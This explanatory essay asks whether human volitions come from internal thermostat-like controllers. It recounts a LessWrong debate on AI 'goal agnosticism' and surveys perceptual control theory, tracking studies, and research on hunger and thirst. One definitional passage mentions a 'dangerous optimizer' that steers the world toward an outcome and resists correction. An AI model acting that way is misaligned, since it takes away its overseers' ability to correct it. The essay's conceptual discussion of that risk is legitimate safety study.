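# Human volition as the work of internal controllers, and whether people could be goal-agnostic

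## The claim that our volitions come from internal thermostats

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by measuring the air, comparing the reading with its setting and switching the heating on or off. The human body regulates its temperature, blood sugar and balance of water and salt in a similar way, which is partly why people shiver, eat and drink. Some psychologists and neuroscientists suggest that much of what people want and choose also comes from internal systems like these. Most people would hesitate to say that a thermostat has goals, even though it has a setting, and it is not obvious whether to say so of a creature whose will is the combined work of many thermostats.

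The question came up in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A user called porby had posted *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, about a property that some AI systems might have. Very roughly, a goal-agnostic system does not push the world toward any particular state unless its input makes it do so. If people build a very powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong goal, they may not get a second try. A system with no goals of its own for the world would let them work up to what they want in small steps and correct mistakes on the way. The best candidates, according to porby, are predictive models, including the language models behind chatbots. In a separate comment, porby wrote that studying the idea closely had made many routes to disaster seem much less likely in late 2023 than in mid-2022.

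Ilio, who calls himself a cognitive neuroscientist in *All of Ilio's Comments + Replies*, commented that he liked the post and thought "goal curious" might be a better name. He asked what minimal changes could make natural selection, children or companies goal-agnostic. Porby replied that there was no way to do it for children, because humans "aren't that kind of thing". Ilio then asked whether one could read the definition so that no changes were needed. Porby answered that people are not goal-agnostic, and was comfortable just asserting it: "I definitely have preferences over world states."

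In a discussion of what "wanting" means, Ilio asked whether a thermostat wants anything. When porby granted that a bare thermostat might count as goal-agnostic, though in an uninteresting way, Ilio objected to the word "uninteresting". He wrote that human volitions seem to come from "a set of internal thermostats that impulse our behaviors", and compared them to two thermostats in a spontaneous fighting dance, but with a few more thermostats.

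A room with a heater set to 22 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C illustrates his picture. At 20 °C both run, because the room is colder than the heater's setting and warmer than the air conditioner's. To an observer, the two would appear to be struggling against each other, although nobody designed them to.

Ilio saw no reason to deny that a person is goal-agnostic if such a pair is. He added that this was why he had earlier imagined people under unusual constraints, which might let someone use "your or my personality as a certified subprogram". In reply, porby said only that a combination of goal-agnostic systems may or may not be goal-agnostic. They also discussed an imagined AI that is curious about what humans would freely choose, and did not agree about that either. Ilio eventually suggested they stop because of diminishing returns.

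Ilio's short comment makes three claims without separating them. They concern where volitions come from, what follows for anything that consists of controllers, and whether someone could use a person as a component. Each would mostly need different evidence to settle it.

### Where volitions come from

Ilio suggests that our acts of will come from something like a *controller* in our bodies and brains. A controller is a system that senses a quantity, compares it with a *set point* and acts to reduce the difference. The set point is the value that a properly working controller keeps the quantity near. For example, if a thermostat's set point is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the thermostat turns on the heating to reduce the three-degree difference.

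How much the suggestion covers depends on what "an act of will" means, and ordinary English uses such terms loosely. A man at a concert might feel a tickle in his throat during the slow movement. He has an *urge* to cough, a felt push toward an act, which he did not choose and would rather not have. He also has a *desire* not to spoil the music for others. A desire is wanting something to be so, and it can last for years without leading to any action (perhaps he has wanted to learn the cello since he was twelve). He decides to hold out until the applause. That is an *intention*, a settled plan to do a certain thing, and he keeps it while his attention returns to the music. When the clapping starts, he coughs on purpose. His willing of that particular act is the *volition*. If the cough had burst out during the slow movement despite his efforts, it would have been a reflex, with no volition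 to explain.

A volition is a person's willing of a particular act. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate mental event or just an intention as it passes into action, but the definition fits both views.

The tickle fits the thermostat story fairly well. Something irritates the airway, the body registers it, and a cough removes it. Waiting for the applause is harder to explain, because it isn't clear what quantity the man is holding steady. A supporter of the story could answer that he is also keeping his embarrassment low, and that his behaviour results from the two controllers pulling against each other. Ilio seems to have something close to this in mind with his fighting thermostats, and it might be right, but it needs independent evidence that a controller for embarrassment exists. A supporter who can invent a new quantity for each new act can redescribe nearly all behaviour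 as the control of something, and the theory then no longer predicts anything.

Ilio also says only that volitions "look as if" they come from thermostats, which is weaker than saying that they do. His verb, "impulse", fits urges better than volitions. A theory could explain every urge the man at the concert has without explaining why he acts on one and not another.

### From two thermostats to a person

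The claim about what follows for a system of controllers uses different terms, mostly from decision theory, the study of rational choice. To have a *preference* is to favour one outcome over another. An *external world state* is how things are outside a system, as opposed to what the system outputs. A thermostat's output is the signal that turns the heating on or off, and the temperature of the room is an external world state.

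A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. In the thread porby gave a toy example. Suppose someone dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and likes garlic a great deal (1,000). Offered garlic bread or cheese, this person takes the garlic bread, since 1,000 − 1 = 999 and 999 beats 100. The numbers need not be written anywhere in the person's head. They are a compact way to describe what the person picks. The example also had a point to make about preferences that lose out: someone who chooses the garlic bread still dislikes bread. (A footnote adds that the dislike is pure invention.)

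As a working definition, a system is *goal-agnostic* if none of its preferences about external world states hold regardless of its input, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a dangerous optimizer. A dangerous optimizer is a capable system that steers the world toward some outcome and resists correction.

For the human case, the most important phrase is "whatever input it receives". The *FAQ* uses chess to show what the phrase allows. A language model given the record of a game between strong players may continue with moves that look like those of someone who wants to win. If it is given a half-finished recipe instead, it shows no sign of that wish, so the apparent preference came with the input. By contrast, a mother who wants her children to be safe seems to want it whether she is at work, on holiday or playing chess. This probably explains why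 porby felt able to assert the point about humans without arguing for it.

The name "goal-agnostic" is easy to misunderstand, and porby is not happy with it, partly because a goal-agnostic system can imitate a goal-driven one so well. The *FAQ* excludes optimizers whose goal a user can swap for any other, though that is a natural way to read the term, because such a machine would always be pursuing some goal in the world. Other researchers use the same word for methods that work without knowing a user's goal. In their sense, a household robot that helped its owner without working out what she was trying to do would be goal-agnostic. If the robot also had a fixed preference for keeping the hallway clear, no matter what anyone told it, it would fail porby's definition.

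Ilio argues, roughly, that a pair of interacting thermostats has no unconditional preferences about the world, that a person's volitions come from a larger set of the same sort of thing, and that a person therefore has no unconditional preferences about the world either. To get from a pair to a larger set, he assumes without saying so that nothing important changes as the thermostats multiply. That holds for some properties but not others, since a wall of red bricks is red but a wall of light bricks can be very heavy. The disagreement here is about whether goal agnosticism is more like colour or more like weight, and porby's remark that it depends on the resulting system doesn't settle this for people in particular.

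Ilio's phrase "look as if" weakens his argument less here than it did earlier. The definition concerns how an observer can describe a system, and porby confirmed in the thread that it does not require the behaviour to come about in any particular way. So if people merely behave like collections of thermostats, that may be enough for the inference, even though it would not show that they have thermostats inside them.

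### Whether a person can serve as a component

A *subprogram* is a component that a larger system calls with an input to get an output. For example, a word processor may pass each word to a spelling checker, which returns "correct" or "incorrect". Ilio doesn't define "certified", but the natural reading is that someone has tested the component well enough for the rest of the system to rely on it.

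He also speaks of using a personality, which may differ from using a living person, since one of his examples puts a digital copy of a mind under an overseer who can stop and restart it. In all of his examples an outside party does the selecting or restarting, so it is hard to say what has earned the certificate. If an overseer throws away every answer that fails a test, the remaining answers will all pass, but the overseer might deserve the credit.

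### How the claims come apart

Even if physiologists proved that controllers produce every human volition, people might still have unconditional preferences about the world. A person's set points for warmth, food and company might be fixed so firmly that she would seek all three whatever anyone said to her, which seems to be exactly what the definition rules out. A critic of Ilio could go further and argue that the thermostat theory, if true, would count against his conclusion, because a controller with a fixed set point is very hard to divert from it. Ilio could answer that the set points are themselves inputs, supplied by genes and upbringing. Who is right depends partly on the *system boundary*, the line between what counts as part of the system and what counts as its input.

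People could be goal-agnostic even if the thermostat theory is false and human choices come from explicit reasoning without controllers. Someone with no internal thermostats could adopt the aims of whatever group he is with, reason well about how to achieve them, and drop them when he leaves. He may not resemble anyone real, but the idea of such a person is coherent.

It seems that a person can be used as a component without being goal-agnostic, and without anyone settling whether volitions come from internal thermostats. A court interpreter takes in a sentence in one language and gives it back in another. Many courts require her to pass an examination and swear an oath, so she is fairly literally a certified component of the trial. She also has goals of her own, such as paying her mortgage, and may have strong views about the verdict. The court relies on her training, her oath, and the chance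 that somebody else in the room would notice a bad translation, rather than on an assumption that she has no preferences about the world.

Goal agnosticism does not make a thing usable. As porby pointed out in the thread, rocks are goal-agnostic, but not in a useful way. A goal-agnostic person might be too changeable for any larger system to depend on.

The claims still bear on one another in places. If controllers produce a person's volitions, someone who knew the set points could predict a fair amount of what that person would do, at least in familiar surroundings. Certifying a component seems to require being able to predict its behavior.

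## How a single control loop works

Ilio's internal thermostats closely resemble the controllers in *perceptual control theory* (PCT), a psychological theory that William Powers and two co-authors first set out in 1960. According to PCT, people and animals make whatever movements keep their perceptions near certain set points. For example, a driver on a windy motorway moves her hands all the time to keep her view of the lane roughly constant. Someone who could see only her hands would struggle to make sense of their movements.

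### Round the loop

Imagine a room with an electric heater whose power can vary smoothly. (An ordinary thermostat only switches things on and off, which makes the arithmetic messier.) Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe this sort of loop with four equations, which hold once everything has settled down:

- Input: p = Ki Qi
- Comparison: e = r − p
- Output: Qo = Ko e
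- Effect on the world: Qi = Kf Qo + Kd D

Qi is the actual temperature of the room, and a sensor turns it into a reading, p. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point, r, to get the error, e. The heater's output, Qo, is the error multiplied by Ko. The last equation describes the room, adding the warmth from the heater to the effect of the disturbance, D, which here is mostly the weather. Each K is a constant that converts an amount at one point in the loop into an amount at the next.

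The reading depends on the heater, and the heater depends on the reading. This sounds circular, but it only means that all four equations have to be true at once. To solve them, start from the input equation and replace Qi with the two terms that make it up, then replace Qo with Ko(r − p):

p = Ki (Kf Ko (r − p) + Kd D)

Once the outer bracket is multiplied out, the error, r − p, has three constants in front of it. Engineers call their product the loop gain, G = Ki Kf Ko. Collecting the p terms on the left gives (1 + G)p = G r + Ki Kd D, and so

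p = G r/(1 + G) + Ki Kd D/(1 + G)

When G is large, the fraction G/(1 + G) is close to 1 and the second term is close to 0, so the reading ends up near the set point regardless of the weather. When G is 0, the reading depends only on the weather.

Suppose the set point is 21 °C and every constant except Ko is 1, so the loop gain equals Ko. D is then the temperature the room would have without heating, and the heater's output is how many degrees it warms the room.

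| Loop gain | Unheated temperature (°C) | Room temperature (°C) | Error | Heater output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20.24 | 0.76 | 15.24 |
| 20 | −5 | 19.76 | 1.24 | 24.76 |
| 200 | 5 | 20.92 | 0.08 | 15.92 |
| 200 | −5 | 20.87 | 0.13 | 25.87 |

When the unheated temperature falls by ten degrees, the room cools by about half a degree at the lower gain and by a twentieth of a degree at the higher one. The room never quite reaches 21 °C, because the heater would be off if the error were zero.

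*Vocal Interactivity in Crowds, Flocks and Swarms* (2019) compares the gain to motivation, since an agent with a gain of zero does nothing about the error and in that sense doesn't care. The comparison is loose because the loop gain includes Kf, which is a property of the room. Moving the same heater into a smaller room would raise the gain without making the heater more motivated.

### Why a controller can look like a reflex

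Someone who could see only the weather and the heater would notice that for every degree the weather turns colder, the heater adds almost exactly one degree of warming. They might naturally conclude that cold weather is a stimulus, that heating is the response, and that the relationship between them shows how the heater works.

The last part is mostly wrong. At high gain Qi hardly changes, so any change in the heater's effect has to cancel the change in the weather's effect:

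Kf ΔQo ≈ −Kd ΔD

Neither constant in this equation belongs to the controller. In the table, making Ko ten times larger changed the heater's response to the cold snap only from 9.5 degrees to just under 10. But if leaky windows halved the warming from each unit of output, the response at the higher setting would roughly double, to 19.8. An observer who took this response as a property of the heater would be mistaking the effect of the house for the heater's own behaviour, an error Powers called the *behavioural illusion*.

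*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) gives the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. If the head follows the bug well, the bug's image hardly moves across the retina. This makes it hard to see how the image's movement could guide the head so accurately, as the obvious account holds.

He found the same thing in people. In his experiments, a person used a handle to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down with a random signal. The person could see the bar but not the signal. Even so, the handle's position correlated above .99 with the signal and normally below .1 with the bar. A psychologist using correlations to look for causes would probably have ruled out the bar, even though it was the only thing the person was watching.

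Powers thought this illusion undermined the basis of experimental psychology. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an experiment with a handle and a bar of light, and the illusion is strong only where the loop gain is high. Still, it can mislead anyone who tries to infer a person's aims from her movements. Powers and colleagues describe a demonstration in which people use a mouse to trace a rectangle with a dot, while the program changes the link between mouse and dot so that the hand moves in something close to a circle. The participants believe that their hands are following the rectangle, and the impression persists even after they learn the truth.

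Onlookers make a related mistake. *Control blindness* describes a video of a woman whose task was to keep a knot over a dot while another person disturbed the knot. Her pen left a pattern, and most viewers thought she meant to draw at least part of it.

### Finding out what a person is controlling

Since movements are such a poor guide to what someone is keeping steady, a researcher needs another method. Powers proposed the *test for the controlled variable*. The researcher guesses which quantity a person or animal is controlling, calculates how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves as far as she calculated, her guess was wrong. If it barely moves, and she can see the person or animal counteracting the disturbance, her guess is probably right or nearly right. She also has to check that the person or animal can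 sense the quantity, because control should fail once she hides it.

The psychologist Richard Marken, one of Powers's co-authors, complains in *The Study of Living Control Systems* (2021) that people often misread this as a test for a "control variable", meaning something in the environment that controls the behaviour. He says he wrote the book partly to restore the "ed" in "controlled".

Powers tried the test with four bars on the screen, each drifting under its own random disturbance. A single handle pushed two of them up and the other two down. People picked a bar and held it still while the rest drifted. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, it began to drift too, but covering any of the others made no difference.

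A later version uses a red ball that drifts from side to side, changes from tall and thin to short and wide, and tips its pole up and down. One slider affects position, shape and tilt equally. The participant silently picks one of these and holds it constant for a minute, after which the program names it from the correlations. Powers and colleagues report that the program is almost never wrong. The mouse movements correlate best with the features the participant was ignoring, because the mouse keeps changing them. In the chosen feature, the mouse's effect and the disturbance cancel, so there is very little variation left to correlate with anything.

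The test can also be used on animals. Powers and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Richard in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and beavers piled mud on it. They conclude that beavers control the loudness of running water, with a set point near zero. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* reports similar experiments by a researcher called Wilsson, whose beavers had no interest in building where the water was still or silent. According to the article, when he fitted a clear pipe through which the beavers could see water leaking out silently, and played the sound of running water somewhere else, they covered the speaker.

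These results make sound a much better candidate than the sight of a leak, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that the noise just triggers building. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether beavers stop building once the noise drops, and whether they try something else when mud fails to muffle it.

### The evidence from tracking

More exact evidence comes from *tracking* tasks, where a person keeps a cursor on a moving target with a mouse or joystick. Powers and colleagues provide a program that records a one-minute run, then adjusts the constants of a control-loop model until its cursor moves as much like the person's as possible. In their example run, the root-mean-square distance between the person's cursor and the target was 10% of the target's range, while the distance between the model's cursor and the person's was 3.6%.

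Anyone who tracks a target well will resemble any machine that tracks it well, whatever goes on inside either of them, so the fitted loop's small misfit wouldn't mean much by itself. But a model that sat exactly on the target would have missed this person's cursor by 10%. The fitted loop came much closer, so it must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. Some of those mistakes seem to have come from reacting late. The best-fitting model usually has a delay of about 133 milliseconds between input and output, and when Powers and colleagues set the delay to zero, the misfit rose from 3.6% to 6%.

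All of these demonstrations come from the theory's proponents. The tracking model was also tested on the same minute of data used to set its constants, which favored it. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) instead fitted models to 20 adults and used them to predict how the same people would track new targets a week later. The average misfit was 1.82% of the target's range, compared with 1.91% for models fitted to other people, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The researchers had also chosen targets that each participant could track with an error below 3%, so even a model that followed the target exactly would probably have done fairly well.

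This supports the general form of the loop more than the idea that it captures what is distinctive about a person. It also isn't independent confirmation, because two of the researchers, Bruce Abbott and Warren Mansell, also co-wrote the 2011 paper.

Independent tests of the theory seem to be rare, and Marken concedes that its methods have stayed somewhat outside mainstream psychology. Recent work more often applies the theory than tests it. For example, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) uses it to examine how precisely an animal can control its voice.

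According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), McRuer and Jex found that pilots change how they respond when the properties of the aircraft change, which shapes the behaviour of pilot and aircraft as a whole. This is good evidence that people work in closed loops. It also suggests that a person's Ko isn't constant, and the four equations don't explain how it changes.

### Is feedback too slow?

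Since about the 1950s, critics have objected that feedback takes too long to guide skilled movement. It takes at least about a tenth of a second for what a person sees to affect her hand. By then the target may have moved, and she would be correcting an error that no longer exists.

High gain can make the problem much worse. Suppose the heater has a gain of 20 and, once a minute, jumps straight to the output that the last reading requires. The room starts at 5 °C, so the error is 16 and the output is 320 degrees of heating. A minute later the room is at 325 °C, and the equation gives about 6,000 degrees of cooling. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers the engineering of such loops, warns that a loop can have negative feedback and still be unstable.

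The remedy is to move the output only part of the way to its new value at each step. Powers worked out that with a loop gain of G the best fraction is 1/(1 + G), and that at twice that fraction the system oscillates forever. With a gain of 20, the heater should move 1/21 of the way from 0 to 320, which gives 15.24, the output in the first row of the table. So a loop can have a high gain and a delay and still remain stable, provided that its output changes gradually. The tracking models change their output gradually in this way, and Powers and colleagues reply to the critics that such a model is neither faster nor slower than a real person.

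The reply works for some movements. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (2020), Parker, Weightman and colleagues had 28 people follow two kinds of target with a cursor. When the target moved unpredictably, the cursor lagged by 221 milliseconds on average, which leaves plenty of time for feedback. The lag was only 54 milliseconds when the target moved in a smooth, regular wave. Vision needs longer than that to affect the hand, so people must have been anticipating somehow.

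The 2020 study also weakens part of the earlier evidence. Powers and colleagues had concluded from the drop in fit that the delay in their model was real. But for unpredictable targets, the overall fit was nearly the same with any delay from zero to about 250 milliseconds, apparently because the model's other constants could compensate.

Parker and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the anticipation without giving up feedback. They added the target's speed to the model's inputs, so that it corrects toward where the target is heading. For regular targets, this fitted people's tracking better than the plain model did once the delay exceeded 170 milliseconds, but it brought no clear benefit for unpredictable ones. An advantage of their model is that it needs no knowledge of the target's path. But they also cite an experiment in which people tracked a repeated stretch of an irregular path more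 accurately than a new one, even when they hadn't noticed the repetition. Speed alone would not explain that, since the target's speed is just as visible the first time.

Many neuroscientists would explain anticipation with a *forward model*, an internal simulation that predicts the result of a movement before sensory feedback arrives. According to *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference* (2018), a dominant theory of action in neuroscience is optimal control, in which the brain looks for the movement with the lowest total cost. In some versions, internal models simulate even the effects of feedback, so the brain can plan a whole movement in advance. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* takes a position in between. It includes Powers's rule for tracking among existing models of continuous correction,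 and proposes that people instead make separate corrections when the error they perceive differs from the one they predicted.

Prediction and feedback can also work together. A darts player can't correct a dart once it has left her hand, so she has to get the movement right in advance. But she sees where the dart lands and adjusts her next throw. *Physical AI* describes the same arrangement in machines, where a pre-planned motion can sit inside a slower feedback loop.

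The plain loop is therefore probably too simple for fast, practised movements. This matters less for Ilio's suggestion, because a person who decides to ring her sister or leave a party has far more than a tenth of a second to notice how things are going.

### What sets the set point?

With or without a forward model, the equations take the set point, r, as given. In a heated room, somebody sets it by turning a dial. Powers thought that engineers' diagrams had misled psychologists because they show the set point as an input from outside. Engineers draw it that way because they build machines for other people to adjust. In a living thing, he argued, processes inside the organism fix the set point, and nobody outside can adjust it. When he asked people to hold the bar in "some other position" of their choice, they held it there as steadily as before.

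Yet an experimenter's words do have some effect, since people mostly keep the bar in the middle when told to. Powers would say that the experimenter has persuaded them to reset their own set points, which seems right, but the equations contain no term for persuasion. He and his colleagues propose that most set points come from controllers higher up in the brain and a few basic ones come from the genes. One can then ask where the higher controllers get their set points.

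The loop also does not specify which quantity a person will control. In an apparatus with four bars and one handle, Powers counted at least 16 things that someone could hold steady, including the position of a single bar and the gap between two bars. Nothing in the apparatus favoured any of these, so he concluded that the person must determine which one is controlled. He was probably right, but a theory of volition would have to explain how the person does this.

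## How bodily needs become wants

If a woman drinks nothing after breakfast, her kidneys will begin to conserve water well before she wants any. Eventually she will want water, and she may leave a good conversation to get it. Both responses keep her blood from becoming too concentrated, but her kidneys conserve water without her wanting or deciding anything.

For water, warmth and perhaps food, inherited physiology seems to determine most of what the loop equations don't specify, so Ilio's suggestion is more likely to be right about these needs than about any others.

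### Keeping warm, drinking and eating

Powers and colleagues treat shivering as a basic control loop that people probably inherit. Sensors in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, measure the body's core temperature. If it drops, the muscles shiver, and the shivering dies down as the blood warms.

A fever shows that the body's set point, the temperature it defends, is separate from its actual temperature. Someone with a rising fever shivers and asks for another blanket at a temperature that would normally make her sweat, because the infection has raised her set point. The same gap between set point and temperature seems to cause both the shivering, which is a reflex, and the request, which is voluntary.

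Thirst works in a similar way, except that the body can't correct a water shortage without behaviour. The kidneys can slow the loss, but the person has to drink to replace the water she has lost. She usually stops before most of the water has passed from her gut into her blood. A controller that sensed only her blood would keep her drinking far too long, so signals from her mouth, throat and gut must give an early estimate of how much she has drunk.

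Powers and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist George Collier on rats in a *closed economy*, which *The Risky Closed Economy* defines as one where an animal earns everything it eats and the experimenter provides no extra food. Collier's rats earned their food by pressing a lever, and they kept eating 20 to 25 g a day as the number of presses required for each gram rose from 20 to 1,000. A rat that ate 20 g a day would have pressed the lever 400 times a day at the lowest requirement and 20,000 times a day at the highest.

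Powers and colleagues argue that reinforcement theory can't explain this. If food strengthens the behaviour that produces it, the rats should press less when each press brings less food. But if they control how much they eat, they should press more.

Collier's own account gives this reading some support. In *The economics of the law of effect*, Collier, Johnson and colleagues (1986) report that rats responded faster when the portions were smaller. Other results suggest that rats don't hold their intake quite so steady. In *Food and water intake as functions of resource consumption costs*, Mathis, Johnson and Collier (1996) gave rats food, water, a nest and a running wheel, and raised the number of presses required for food and water. The rats consumed less in each bout and had more bouts, but not enough to make up the difference. In *Labor Supply and Consumption of Food in a Closed Economy*,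 Madden, Dake and colleagues (2005) even cite the 1986 paper as evidence that animals eat less when food takes more work to get.

A control loop can account for a modest decline in food intake. Requiring more presses per gram lowers the loop gain, because each press brings less food. Suppose, for illustration, that a rat's set point is 25 g a day and its loop gain is 200 when a gram takes 20 presses.

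| Presses per gram | Loop gain | Food per day (g) | Presses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 24.9 | 498 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 12.5 | 50,000 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 5 | 80,000 |

Over the range of presses required for food that Powers and colleagues mention, this imaginary rat eats between 20 and 25 g, much as the real ones did. As the requirement rises further, the rat eats far less but presses more and more, approaching a ceiling of 100,000 presses a day. Real animals, as Madden and colleagues explain, usually work harder only until the requirement reaches a certain level, and then work less.

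The animals are unlikely to be too weak by then, judging by four pigeons that Madden and colleagues studied. The birds could peck a key for food pellets for 22.5 hours a day. At the highest requirement, 768 pecks for three pellets, two of them ate so little that their weight fell to 70% of normal, and the researchers stopped. They then kept the average requirement the same but let the number of pecks vary at random, so that any peck might produce food. On the first day, one of the two birds pecked over 128,000 times and the other over 97,000.

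So these birds went badly short of food though they could have worked much harder. A simple control loop with a large error and plenty of spare output would have used that output. The pigeons' effort seems to have depended on when a peck might bring food as well as on how much food they needed.

### Hunger ahead of need

Researchers also had a thermostat-like account of how the brain produces hunger. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional view that when an animal goes without food, gradual changes in hormones such as leptin and ghrelin activate a group of cells in the hypothalamus, the *AgRP neurons*. In this view, the neurons produce a drive to eat that lasts until a meal brings the hormones back to their earlier levels.

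*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner et al., 2019) cites evidence that mice eat voraciously when researchers stimulate AgRP neurons and can starve when they silence them. But in a hungry mouse, these neurons fall quiet within seconds of the sight or smell of food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet throughout the meal. If their activity were the error that drives eating, the mouse should lose interest just as the food arrives.

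Chen and colleagues suspected that the neurons produce a hunger that outlasts their activity. They stimulated the cells for 15 minutes while the mice had no food, then stopped and let the mice eat for an hour. Ordinary mice ate a great deal. Mice that couldn't make neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule the neurons release, ate no more than they did without stimulation. When the researchers switched the stimulation on and off every two minutes with food always present, ordinary mice ate about as much with it off as with it on, while the mice without neuropeptide Y stopped eating within seconds each time it was turned off. The lingering hunger took about 47 minutes to decay.

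Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which mice without this molecule had nearly normal appetites and weights, so something else can apparently take its place. Their own result still explains how a mouse can keep eating after its hunger neurons have gone quiet. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, the neurons also need feedback from the gut to stay quiet after the animal has eaten.

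Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, found that AgRP neurons also become more active before an energy shortage develops. When the researchers took food away from mice at lights-out, the neurons became much more active within an hour, although blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin had not yet changed significantly. Part of the signal probably came from a nearby group of cells, which became less active when a hungry mouse saw food and more active when the food disappeared. Silencing these cells long-term made mice eat persistently less.

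This is a preprint, and Walker and colleagues suggest that the cells may respond to a failed search for food, which is a simpler process than forecasting. Either way, a thermostat like this would turn the heating off as soon as someone brought in firewood and turn it back on when someone took the firewood away, even though the room's temperature had not changed.

Physiologists call regulation in advance of need *allostasis*, a term that Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988. An early example, according to *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, is Pavlov's discovery that signs of food make animals secrete saliva and digestive juices before they eat. In mice, hunger neurons also follow a daily rhythm, whether or not the animal has just eaten. *From identity to function*, a review of the brain's feeding circuits, suggests that this rhythm may help prevent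 an energy shortage during the hours of rest.

Powers and colleagues have an answer to this sort of evidence, although they don't use the word allostasis. Suppose cold air blows on an animal's skin a few seconds before its core temperature drops. They propose that the nervous system gradually connects the feeling of cold air to the sensor side of the temperature loop. The animal then starts to shiver as soon as the air blows, and its core hardly cools. If a tone regularly comes before the air, the tone may eventually start the shivering.

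This keeps the control loop but changes its input. Something similar might be true of hunger neurons, so allostasis doesn't refute the idea of internal controllers, but it does make them harder to identify. If a controller senses a mixture of what the blood contains and what the animal has learned to expect, nobody can determine the error from a blood test alone.

### Is there a set point for weight?

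A quantity can stay steady without a controller, so the fact that many adults stay within a few kilograms of the same weight for years doesn't prove that weight is another controlled quantity. Suppose a man burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram he weighs, and always eats 2,100 a day. At 70 kg he burns exactly what he eats. If he weighs more than that, he slowly loses weight, and if he weighs less, he gains it, so he drifts back to 70 kg although nothing in him senses his weight. If he starts eating 2,400 a day, his weight will settle at 80 kg. Researchers call this kind of balance a *settling point*.

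Powers's test for the controlled variable can distinguish the two, using extra food as the disturbance. *Putting behavior back into feeding behavior* (2002), by a former student of Collier's, describes experiments in which people did not eat less after being overfed, and did not change how much they ate at meals when researchers added or removed a snack or a breakfast.

These results favour a settling point, at least over the period the experiments covered. A slow controller might take weeks to have a noticeable effect, and it could change how much energy a person burns instead of how much she eats. Experience may also affect whatever regulates weight. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* found that exposing young mice to sensory cues related to fat altered the responses of their hunger neurons for life. If weight does have a set point, what an animal encounters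 when young may partly determine it.

### Reward as a shrinking distance

A rat can be very hungry without knowing that a lever will bring food. It has to learn which things meet its needs, whereas a controller with a fixed output, such as shivering, doesn't have to learn this.

Powers and colleagues propose a process they call *reorganisation*. As long as some vital quantity stays away from its inherited set point, connections in the nervous system change at random. Once a change brings the quantity back, the changes slow and stop, and the animal keeps the new arrangement. Powers and colleagues named a demonstration of this after *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims straight while its surroundings improve and turns in a random direction more often when they get worse. The method works for a bacterium, but random changes could take a very long time to find a useful arrangement in a brain with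 billions of connections.

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a more directed account called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program uses the rewards that follow its acts to learn which ones to repeat. Most reinforcement learning theories assume that food or water is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin defined an act's reward as how much closer the act brings the body's state to its set points.

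For two needs, water and salt, the simplest version measures this distance as one would on a map:

D = √(water deficit² + salt deficit²)

reward = D before the act − D after it

An animal with a water deficit of 3 and a salt deficit of 4 is at a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks until its thirst is gone, the salt deficit remains and the distance is 4, so the reward for drinking is 1. If it had lacked only water, the same drink would have reduced the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. One need can therefore make it less rewarding to satisfy another. Dehydrated animals do lose their appetite for food, as Walker and colleagues mention, but this could instead be because digestion uses water.

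With the map-like distance and a single need, every sip of the same size gives the same reward, however thirsty the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula allows other exponents. If the drive is the square of the deficit, reducing the deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while reducing it from 1 to 0 gives only 1. This fits experience better, since a glass of water is more satisfying when you are thirsty from a long run.

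Whatever formula gives the distance, the rewards from a series of acts add up neatly. If the animal starts at distance D₀ and reaches D_T after T acts, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every distance in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. In the example, drinking first earns 1 and then eating salt earns 4. If the animal eats the salt first, it earns 2 and then 3. Both orders add up to 5, the original distance. An animal that seeks reward will therefore bring its body toward the set points, but the total reward is the same however quickly it gets there and whichever route it takes.

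This changes if the animal *discounts* later rewards, which means that it counts them for less. Suppose each reward counts for nine tenths as much for every step of delay. Water first is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and salt first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so it pays to deal with the larger deficit first. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

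With discounting, the intermediate distances no longer cancel. Each one reduces the animal's total reward, and the earliest reduce it most. Keramati and Gutkin concluded that discounting leads an animal to take the shortest path to its set points.

It also means that an animal gains nothing by making itself thirsty in order to drink. Going from no deficit to a deficit of 3 counts as −3, and drinking one step later counts as only 2.7, so the animal ends up slightly worse off. People don't entirely fit this. Some skip lunch before a feast, and others sit in a sauna partly for the cold lake afterwards. Under the theory, the reward would have to come from something else, perhaps the taste of the food or the company.

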